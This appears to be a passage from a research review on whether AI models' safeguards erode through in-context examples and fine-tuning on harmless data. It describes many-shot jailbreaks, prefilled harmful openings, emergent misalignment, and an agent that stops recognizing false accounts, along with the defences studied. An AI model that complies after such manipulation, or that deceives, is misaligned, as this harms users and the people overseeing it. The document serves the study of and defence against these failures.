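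Selection can rely on outside evidence or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, got outside evidence from a simulator that could detect checkmate. Mathematicians mostly used discernment, which improved with practice even though no machine was checking their proofs. Byrnes agrees with Pope that a learner can improve itself only if it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, but he thinks Pope overlooks how discernment itself can grow. He also thinks Pope's account of the human leap covers how people share ideas but neglects how they select and build on them.

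A frozen model lacks accumulation, whereas a person who realizes that a belief is false can drop it for good, and a scientific community can remove it from the textbooks. In 2025 Byrnes judged that public models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, because what they selected did not last. Agents with memory stores and models with frequent weight updates now have some accumulation.

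An AI system can add to what it knows during deployment by keeping notes, but people disagree about how far this can go. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra and whose context is then given several textbooks on it. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because it would have to make sense of all the unfamiliar concepts again each time it wrote a word. Another participant replied that the model could write itself explanations that were easier to use than the textbooks. If Byrnes is right, a system will need changes to its weights to accumulate far-reaching new knowledge, and those changes are harder to inspect and undo than notes.

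Accumulating knowledge affects values because it creates new options. Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to pass on their genes, so she gives them a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people's own discoveries have put them in conditions she never tested them in, and they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

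Some writers reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, because people still have children and haven't died out. Byrnes answers that her satisfaction depends on the goals we imagine for her, and that what matters is her surprise.

Learning can also change the concepts that a model's values depend on. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche raises the problem that a model may stop refusing a request because it has learned to classify the request differently. A bookkeeping agent might come to think of moving a cost into the next quarter as a timing adjustment. It could dislike false accounts as strongly as before without recognizing that it was producing them. Testing whether it approved of false accounts would not reveal the change.

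Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, operators can stay present, and Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a large difference. A person who takes part in nearly every step can say what she thinks of each new option as it appears, and he is happy with people using models this way. He doesn't expect it to last, because he thinks tenfold gains in research productivity would need systems that run the whole research loop themselves. Those systems' good motives would then have to survive without human help. He leaves open whether a system could apply its inventiveness to a technical problem without ever applying it to its own motives.

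Supervision can also become a formality. A reader of Byrnes's review suggested that people could ask an AI what a plan would lead to and then judge by their own taste. Byrnes replied that the AI would choose what to tell them and how to frame it. He also worries about what people would ask for. Governments already fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries risks far greater than its benefits, and an obedient AI would not correct that.

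Supervision is a matter of degree, and a useful measure is how much a system learns between informed corrections. Natural selection made one adjustment per 1.2 billion updates, and that adjustment wasn't informed. The optimists' arguments are strongest when a system learns little between corrections, and Soares's are strongest when it learns a lot.

### Where the predictions differ

The three views disagree about four things that researchers can measure.

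| Question | The world corrects only skills | Values adapt too | Adaptation follows its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harmless data weaken values? | It leaves flaws in place and may add new ones by accident | Rarely, and corrections in the data improve them | It depends on which examples the data contains |
| Do unused skills decay under the same conditions? | They may, but they recover once the model needs them | Yes, at least as much as values | Yes, if the data neglects both equally |
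| Does feedback from use reward the wrong thing? | Often, unless someone designs it carefully | Seldom, where people can see the results | In some jobs and not others |
| Do good examples restore values as readily as bad ones undo them? | No | Yes | Yes, if they are equally numerous and forceful |

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. Examples that called for large changes to the weights did the most harm and moved models back towards their pretrained behavior. Those that called for moderate changes taught the task with little loss of safety. The effect depended on the data, but the return towards pretrained behavior suggests that adaptation can also have a default direction.

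Asking whether unused skills also decay helps distinguish a special weakness of values from ordinary forgetting. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the loss of safety in fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. One reason to expect this, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that no barrier separates the weights that hold safety training from those that hold skills. A fair comparison would use a skill the model learned in post-training, at about the same time as its refusals and with about as much practice. If the skill and the refusals decay equally, values have no special weakness at that stage. Researchers could then return the model to work that requires the skill and also gives it an incentive to misbehave, and see whether only the skill returns.

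Researchers could test the effect of feedback by varying what the raters see. Some copies of an agent would learn from raters who see only its summaries, and other copies from raters who see the full accounts. If honesty falls in the first group and rises in the second, the feedback is responsible. If it falls in both, even though the better-informed raters reward honesty, the result would be a serious problem for the optimists.

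The question about restoring values is the easiest to get wrong, because models usually act as intended to begin with. If each bad example halves the odds that a model acts as intended and each good example doubles them, five bad examples take a model from 99% to about 76%, while five good ones would have taken it from 99% to 99.97%. The bad examples look far more powerful, but five good ones would bring the damaged model back to 99%. Researchers should therefore damage a model first and count how many good examples it takes to repair it, in new situations as well as familiar ones. If five examples do the damage and the repair takes fifty, values are easier to lose than to regain. To show that this is specific to values, researchers would have to run the same test on a skill from the same stage of training and find that it came back more easily.

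## Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the easiest route of adaptation to measure because a researcher can count the examples. She can put one example in the prompt, then two, then two hundred, and record how the model behaves each time. She can use this method to measure how quickly a model picks up both skills and bad behavior.

### Skills and misbehavior on the same kind of curve

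The best-known comparison is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak does this by including many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Five such examples had no visible effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently. The team also tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral on yes-or-no questions that measure malign traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give the harmful answers.

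The change between those points was smooth. Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer, so a lower number means a more compliant model. After *n* examples, this number was close to a power law, *C* × *n*^(−α), in some cases with a constant added. *C* sets the starting point and α sets how fast the model learns from further examples.

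Suppose that *C* is 8 and α is one half. The probability of the harmful answer is about 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. It rises smoothly, so the safety training doesn't suddenly fail at a particular number of examples. Even the first few examples raise the probability, but by too little to show up in a count of harmful answers.

When Anil and colleagues gave models examples from six question sets unrelated to harm, including trivia, common sense and logic, performance followed the same kind of power law. They also showed that a simplified version of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, could produce such curves. They concluded that models may learn from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanism. If so, it could be hard to stop a model learning from bad examples without making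 it worse at learning from good ones. The similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, since quite different processes can follow power laws.

Safety training changed the starting point more than the rate. As Anthropic's models went through ordinary post-training, *C* rose but α did not fall. In the invented case, doubling *C* to 16 cuts the probability after one example from 0.03% to about one in nine million. The model still reaches 37%, but after 256 examples instead of 64. A tester who sent only short prompts would think the problem had almost disappeared, even though the training had only quadrupled the number of examples needed to reach 37%.

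Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten examples of harmful ones, and tested them with up to thirty. The models again started out less likely to answer harmfully, but that likelihood rose with added examples at nearly the same rate as before.

### Prior odds and evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In pretraining, a model encounters many kinds of text. When it reads a prompt, it behaves roughly as if it were working out which kind it is looking at, and each example is a piece of evidence. With two possibilities, a text in which the assistant complies with harmful requests and one in which it doesn't, their law implies:

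odds after *n* examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(*Kn*)

The prior odds are the odds of the harmful kind of text before the model has read any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable each example is in the harmful kind of text than in the other kind. *K* measures how much the model learns from each example, since some are longer or more informative than others.

If *K* = 1 and the ratio is 2, every example doubles the odds. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 then become about even after ten examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, or 1 to 1,000,000, they become about even after twenty examples, ten more than before.

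Arora and colleagues used their law to compare two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The Base version had only been through pretraining, while the Instruct version had also had post-training. They tested both on harmful requests and on three sets of personality questions. Post-training lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviors, but given enough examples, the fitted odds for both versions rose until the unsafe pattern was almost certain. This suggests that post-training did not reduce the model's ability to learn the unsafe pattern from examples.

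That may depend on how much post-training a model gets. Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences so they could vary the amount of fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning mostly shifted the priors, whereas heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models knew about the patterns it was meant to suppress. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. The team suggests that developers may use too little computing power on post-training, compared with pretraining, to damage that knowledge.

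Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three laws that make no Bayesian assumptions, using seven models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but they showed this only on the small artificial models. They therefore describe real models' behavior as compatible with Bayesian learning and don't claim to have proved that models learn this way.

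The estimate that ten more examples offset a thousandfold cut in the prior odds also depends on a simplification. The basic law counts the hundredth example as heavily as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a law with diminishing returns fits well. The logarithm of the odds grows with *n*^(1−α), where *n* is the number of examples and α measures how quickly the returns diminish. If α is one half and ten examples overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000, then overcoming 1 to 1,000,000 takes forty. Offsetting the thousandfold cut then takes thirty more examples instead of ten, so safety training protects more than the basic law implies, though still much less than a thousandfold improvement suggests.

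Bigelow and colleagues strengthen the case for a shared mechanism. Their formula described how Llama 3.1 8B took on psychopathic and narcissistic personas from examples. It also worked for harmless traits, such as an interest in science, and for a task that required learning scrambled labels for sentences from financial news. For the personas, the predicted number of examples needed to make the model switch had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number.

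### Training that slows the learning of bad examples

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training can weaken a model's learning from bad examples in the prompt without weakening its learning from examples in general. This might be unexpected if one mechanism does all this learning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples. Some showed a long run of bad behavior followed by a proper response, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles.

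In one test, Ackerman and Panickssery used prompts containing examples of an assistant insulting its user. After 48 examples, AI judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the trained model's. The trained model's learning curve for insults was almost flat, so training had changed how quickly it learned from the examples as well as its starting point. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had failed because they used more varied formats for their training prompts.

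They also measured the same model's skill, which few of these studies do. In one task, the model saw rows of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by a row of the words "odds" and "evens", and had to work out the rule without instructions. The trained model learned this as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies in about 53% of comparisons and the trained model's in about 20%. This preference seems to have been mostly about style.

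The result covers one small model that could read only about 8,000 tokens, so the curve might not stay flat in a longer prompt. But it is evidence against the idea that a model must be open to bad examples in order to learn in context. It also fits Yudkowsky's claim that values need deliberate correction, since the improvement came from training that two researchers designed for that purpose.

### Whether larger models learn misbehavior faster

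Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones tended to learn faster from examples, needing fewer bad examples to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. If this held generally, it would be a clear case of danger growing with capability, because the larger model's greater skill at learning makes it easier to mislead.

Later figures for deployed models don't follow that pattern. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much more capable, were about 10%. The main results give all these figures for 32 examples, but a separate curve shows Llama's rate at 64 examples and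 Qwen's at 256. More examples still made attacks on stronger models more successful, with rates at 256 examples of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

These models differ in safety training as well as size, so the figures don't refute Anil and colleagues, who compared models from one family. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds no single trend. Some safety properties improve with size, some get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results. Most of the studies it covers used only two to five sizes or mixed different families, and many stopped at 70 billion weights. Larger models may well learn faster when everything else is equal, but in practice better safety training can outweigh that effect.

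### Bad examples and ordinary use

The shared curve is good evidence that a model can learn misbehavior the same way it learns a skill, but much weaker evidence that learning a skill causes misbehavior. Anil and colleagues gave models harmful examples when they measured harmful answers, and trivia examples when they measured trivia. To test whether learning a skill erodes a model's values, they would have had to fill a prompt with useful work and then check whether the model still refused harmful requests, which they didn't do.

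A model that can learn a firm's filing scheme from three labeled complaints is useful because it follows the examples a user gives it. A user who shows it hundreds of answers chosen because they are harmful is exploiting the same tendency. This matters a great deal for defending a model against misuse, but a bookkeeper who pastes in invoices all day isn't choosing examples to make the model misbehave.

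Under the Bayesian law, her invoices could weaken the model's safeguards only if they were more likely to appear in a text with a harmful assistant than in one with a harmless assistant. A correctly filed invoice is about equally likely in both, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, ten thousand invoices leave the odds of a harmful assistant unchanged. If it is 1.001, they multiply those odds by about 22,000, while a ratio of 0.999 would make the model safer by about as much. If the evidence has diminishing returns and grows only with the square root of the number of examples, ten thousand invoices with a ratio of 1.001 raise the odds by only about 10%.

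The risk from ordinary use depends on whether ordinary material in the prompt pushes a system toward better or worse behavior, and on how quickly that effect fades. Experiments with deliberately harmful examples measure neither. A push toward worse behavior seems plausible in some cases, such as when an agent retrieves stored memories of its own successful shortcuts, or when a user who likes flattery has a long conversation with the system.

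A model that begins to comply may not have changed its aims, either. Chen and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as they read the same harmful request after increasing numbers of bad examples. With one example, the activity resembled what the models usually produced for harmful requests, but by 16 examples it resembled what they produced for harmless ones. This result comes from a two-dimensional summary of very complicated activity, so it isn't conclusive, but it fits Knoche's worry that a model may stop refusing because it now classifies the request differently.

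### From narrow examples to broad misbehavior

Examples of one kind of bad behavior in a prompt would be more worrying if they also led the model to misbehave in other ways. Anil and colleagues tested this by taking the examples from one topic and the final request from another. Examples about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for help with deception, but examples from a wide range of other topics did, about as well as examples of deception. Results were similar for most of the topics they tried.

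In the Bayesian picture, a series of examples in which an assistant helps with discrimination has two possible explanations. The assistant may help with anything, or it may help with discrimination but refuse other harmful requests. The second explanation fits the examples equally well and departs less from the model's training. Examples from many topics rule it out.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can have much broader effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the standard case, in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code leads a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated things. Most of this behavior disappears if the training presents the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose matters more than the code itself. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*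 (2026), researchers have reproduced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks, though some argue that training on only narrow data is unrealistic.

The work on persona subspaces also proposes a cause of broad misbehavior. It finds that fine-tuning on bad data from any of four unrelated fields uses the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misbehavior in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields made broad misbehavior worse, which matches what Anil and colleagues found with varied examples in the prompt.

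Both lines of work suggest that bad examples bring out a character the model can already imitate, but their results differ on how readily this happens. Fine-tuning on thousands of narrow examples affected unrelated conversations, while narrow examples in a prompt left Claude 2.0's other safeguards intact. The tests also measured different behaviors, and a model might start showing one well before the other. Claude 2.0 had to agree to a request that its safety training covered directly, whereas the fine-tuned models volunteered bad advice in answer to innocent questions.

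### Good examples as protection

If examples can undo a safeguard, they may also be able to restore it. In the Bayesian law, an example of a refusal counts as evidence against the harmful kind of text. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) write this as a running total that starts at the logarithm of the prior odds, rises with each harmful example and falls with each good one. If a refusal lowers the total as much as a harmful answer raises it, a hundred refusals should cancel a hundred harmful answers.

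Adding refusals to the prompt as a defense against harmful requests has had mixed results in experiments. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals ahead of a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning brought it down to 2%. Chen and colleagues placed a single refusal after the harmful request, and the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%.

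They then moved the same refusal to see how much its position mattered. It lowered the rate only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to treat many different harmful requests the same way, so a single refusal makes them much more likely to refuse. This could explain why one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful answers, but not why it fails to do so from the start of the prompt. The simple Bayesian law can't explain that either, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same odds. Models seem to give extra weight to text near the end of the prompt.

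Adding a refusal might make a model refuse everything, so Chen and colleagues checked for this. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On another, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Llama's average score on seven tests of skill fell only slightly, from 33.9 to 33.6.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that handle images as well as text, and found a larger drop in performance when they added eight good examples to every prompt. The average score of Qwen3-VL-30B, a recent open model, fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and its score on mathematics problems with pictures fell from 79.0 to 75.6. They reduced the drop by adding a separate detector that estimates each request's risk. Harmless requests get no extra examples, plainly harmful ones are refused, and only uncertain ones get the good examples.

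In these results, good examples can restore refusals more easily than bad ones undo them, or much less easily, depending on where they appear, so counting examples is misleading. A single refusal at the end can reverse the damage from dozens of bad examples, while several at the start may do almost nothing. An operator can use this because it controls what goes last. But all these tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests. They don't show whether one good example could restore other values, such as honesty in an agent that had read hundreds of misleading accounts.

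Good examples also add little when a model already behaves well. After Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly, further harmless examples in the prompt no longer made harmless responses more likely.

### Longer reasoning as protection

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning joins the examples in the context. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more reasoning helps a model resist bad examples. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini mathematics problems along with a passage they told the models to ignore. The passage contained many worked examples with wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem.

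Longer passages misled the models more often. But for a passage of any given length, the share of wrong answers tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though it sometimes rose first. When the examples multiplied every correct answer by seven, models that did very little reasoning were hard to mislead, apparently because they couldn't work out the pattern well enough to follow it. Some extra reasoning made them better at copying the mistake, and still more reasoning helped them ignore it.

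Longer reasoning also makes these models better at ordinary tasks, so skill and obedience to the rules seem to improve together here. But the mathematics problems had clear rules. When Zaremba and colleagues used bad examples to encourage answers to harmful requests, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% for a reworded set, and longer reasoning made no clear difference. They thought this was because it was often hard to decide whether an answer broke the rules.

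That exception matters for the argument about values. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule it already has, but if the rule is unclear, a cleverer model may only get better at finding a reading that permits the answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can do better with more time to think but still needs someone to write the law.

More reasoning also made the models harder for human testers to break, though the effect was uneven. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack on o1-preview at its lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at its highest. The three settings in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

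Later work has narrowed the claim. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved safety or left it unchanged when an attacker could see only the final answer. When the attacker could also see the reasoning, longer reasoning made models less safe. For example, a model might describe something dangerous while deciding not to help with it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks well. Khattar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in test-time reinforcement learning.

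### Models released in 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, but the newest open models tested still learn from harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests included the Qwen3-VL family, found that attacks succeeded more often when the prompt contained more harmful examples and when those examples made up a larger share of it, as their law predicts.

For the leading closed models, developers' own assessments are encouraging but general. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of its earlier Opus 4.8. The assessment counted both deception by the model and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behavior.

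An overall rating of this kind can't show whether developers have slowed the model's learning from bad examples or only lowered its prior odds of behaving badly. A model with very low prior odds and an unchanged learning rate could get the same rating as one that had stopped learning from bad examples. To tell them apart, a developer would have to publish the whole curve, from one example up to as many as the model's context can hold.

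## Fine-tuning on harmless data

A researcher can test whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safeguards by training a released model on useful, harmless material, then checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. Several teams have run this experiment. The results matter to any business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, because a loss of safety would be unintended and few customers would think to test for it.

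### The 2023 experiments

The best-known early results come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of instructions and answers, with one pass through each. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures.

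Before and after training, Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5, rose in every case.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
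| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others, perhaps because the original safety training covered those topics less thoroughly. The models could still do harmless tasks well, so fine-tuning had not damaged their abilities in general. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness.

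### Newer models

The effect also occurs in small open models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. Both models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after training on either dataset. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests, while another that differed only in its seed fulfilled 82%.

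Some of the answers included in these figures were harmless. When one fine-tuned Llama was asked for political insults, it predicted that the economy would be a disaster, and the automatic evaluator counted this as fulfilling the request.

The same training made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini safer on average. According to its log, OpenAI checked the fine-tuned model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that it also added other safeguards. If so, the result shows that a provider can protect its customers from the effect, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning alone would have done to the model.

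In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (October 2026) trained models to complete Python code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. Every model ended up less safe than it started, whatever the order. On average, the attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B, from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, and from 2.1% to 8.5% for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

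Training on science questions raised Llama's compliance rate by 4.6 percentage points when they came first, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when they came last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that a task's effect depends on the training before it. This apparent dependence may come partly from measuring the effect in percentage points. The difference is much smaller in terms of odds. The science questions multiplied Llama's odds of complying by 1.9 when they came first and by 1.7 or 2.5 when they came last.

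Fine-tuning on code raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% in one of the orders where it came after the other two tasks. So harmless training can make a model safer if earlier training has already made it unsafe enough.

Some newer models seem to lose less safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in *Safety Offset Learning*, and found that ordinary harmless datasets weakened their safety only modestly. The losses were much larger when the harmless data specifically taught the models to answer questions they would otherwise have refused. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless data also weakens safety in models that process sound.

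The effect still appears after three years of new models, but its size now ranges from almost nothing to tens of points. The open models in these studies have at most nine billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Refusals that rest on the first few words

One proposed cause is that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

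Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version that had only been through pretraining gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this rate fell to 2.1% when researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. A model with no safety training can therefore look almost as safe as one that has it, if its replies are made to start with a refusal.

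The researchers then compared the two versions' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. So safety training had made the model unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop it from continuing one. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

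Harmless data could easily disturb a safeguard that depends on the model opening its reply with a refusal. For example, a model trained to summarize conversations learns to start the summary immediately. If that makes it more likely to start any task immediately, it will begin fewer replies with a refusal, even though the data contains no harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues tested this by penalizing changes to the first five tokens of the model's answers during fine-tuning. Ordinary training on conversation summaries had raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, it rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize nearly as well, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. The penalty reduced performance more on school mathematics, where the model scored 37.4 after training instead of 41.7. This is strong evidence that much of the damage happens at the start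 of the answer, at least in Llama 2.

Developers can also train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. Afterwards, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it only 2.8% of the time. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced the model's safety less than it did without this training.

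More recent training methods still have the weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a method that trains in stages suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly over their whole length as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer goes on. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still be able to recognize the harm, but have lost the habit of stopping.

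### Forgetting, similarity and the pull of pretraining

Forgetting is a simpler explanation. Training adjusts weights to suit the new data, and if none of that data involves refusing, training won't correct an adjustment that happens to weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues tested part of this idea by replacing the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with Llama's own answers. The questions and training procedure stayed the same, but the loss of safety was far smaller.

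So the loss comes mainly from learning something new, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. The result also shows that a lack of practice isn't enough to cause much forgetting. Neither version of the data gave Llama practice at refusing harmful requests, but training on its own answers required little change to its weights. This fits the finding by Bach and colleagues that examples requiring large changes do the most harm.

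Models can also forget general skills while learning to follow human preferences, a problem addressed in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026). If later training tends to weaken what a model learned earlier, fine-tuning may reduce safety mainly because safety is usually the last thing developers teach before customers train the model further.

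A third explanation is that some harmless data resembles data that would teach a model to comply with harmful requests. For example, a customer may ask how to kill a frozen program. If an overcautious model would refuse, training it to answer makes the same kind of change as training it to help with a murder. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also gives similarity between datasets a central place in its mathematical account of the loss of safety.

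But similarity of this kind isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer two sets of harmless requests, which the model had initially refused 91% and 94% of the time. One copy then complied with 69% of harmful requests and the other with 5%. The second copy complied less because it could fit its data by learning a narrow exception, while the first had to become less inclined to refuse in general.

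The last explanation is that models spring back towards their pretrained state. A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so its earlier habits may be more firmly fixed. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calls this proposal "elasticity", and Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples moved models back towards pretrained behavior. But elasticity alone doesn't explain why training on code made some of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models safer. It should also affect helpful habits from post-training, such as following a requested format, so it gives no reason to expect values to suffer more than skills learned at the same stage.

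Fine-tuning may not erase what safety training taught. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that, in one mathematical respect, fine-tuned models still respond to harmful content much as the original models did. It suggests that safety behavior has moved to weights with less influence on the answer, which would make that behavior easier to restore.

### Gentler training

Careful training avoids much of the loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on three harmless datasets and varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the batch size (the number of examples behind each adjustment), and the number of adjustments. Well-chosen settings cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the models worse at their tasks. The team counted unsafe responses by searching for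 keywords, a crude method, but the drop is large.

They also kept a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out sudden changes. This preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data. Their results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken safety, contrary to a common belief.

Other teams have found the same sensitivity to training settings. In the 2023 experiments, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at high learning rates, and recommends a lower rate as a simple precaution.

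The kind of training may also matter. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, it writes its own answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after each kind of training, mostly in mathematics. Supervised training raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

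Cho and colleagues explain this with a formula. Suppose a model can approach a request in several ways, and approach *r* succeeds with probability *g*(*r*). Ideal training then gives:

new probability of *r* = old probability of *r* × exp(*g*(*r*)/β) ÷ *Z*

Here β sets how strongly training resists change, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, training multiplies their probabilities by the same amount and the model stays as safe as before. But suppose β is 0.5, 90% of a model's approaches are safe, and only the unsafe ones succeed. Training multiplies the probability of the unsafe ones by about 7.4 before rescaling, and their share rises from 10% to 45%.

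The formula treats each request separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics could therefore change how the model answers a request about weapons, even though no reward applied to that request.

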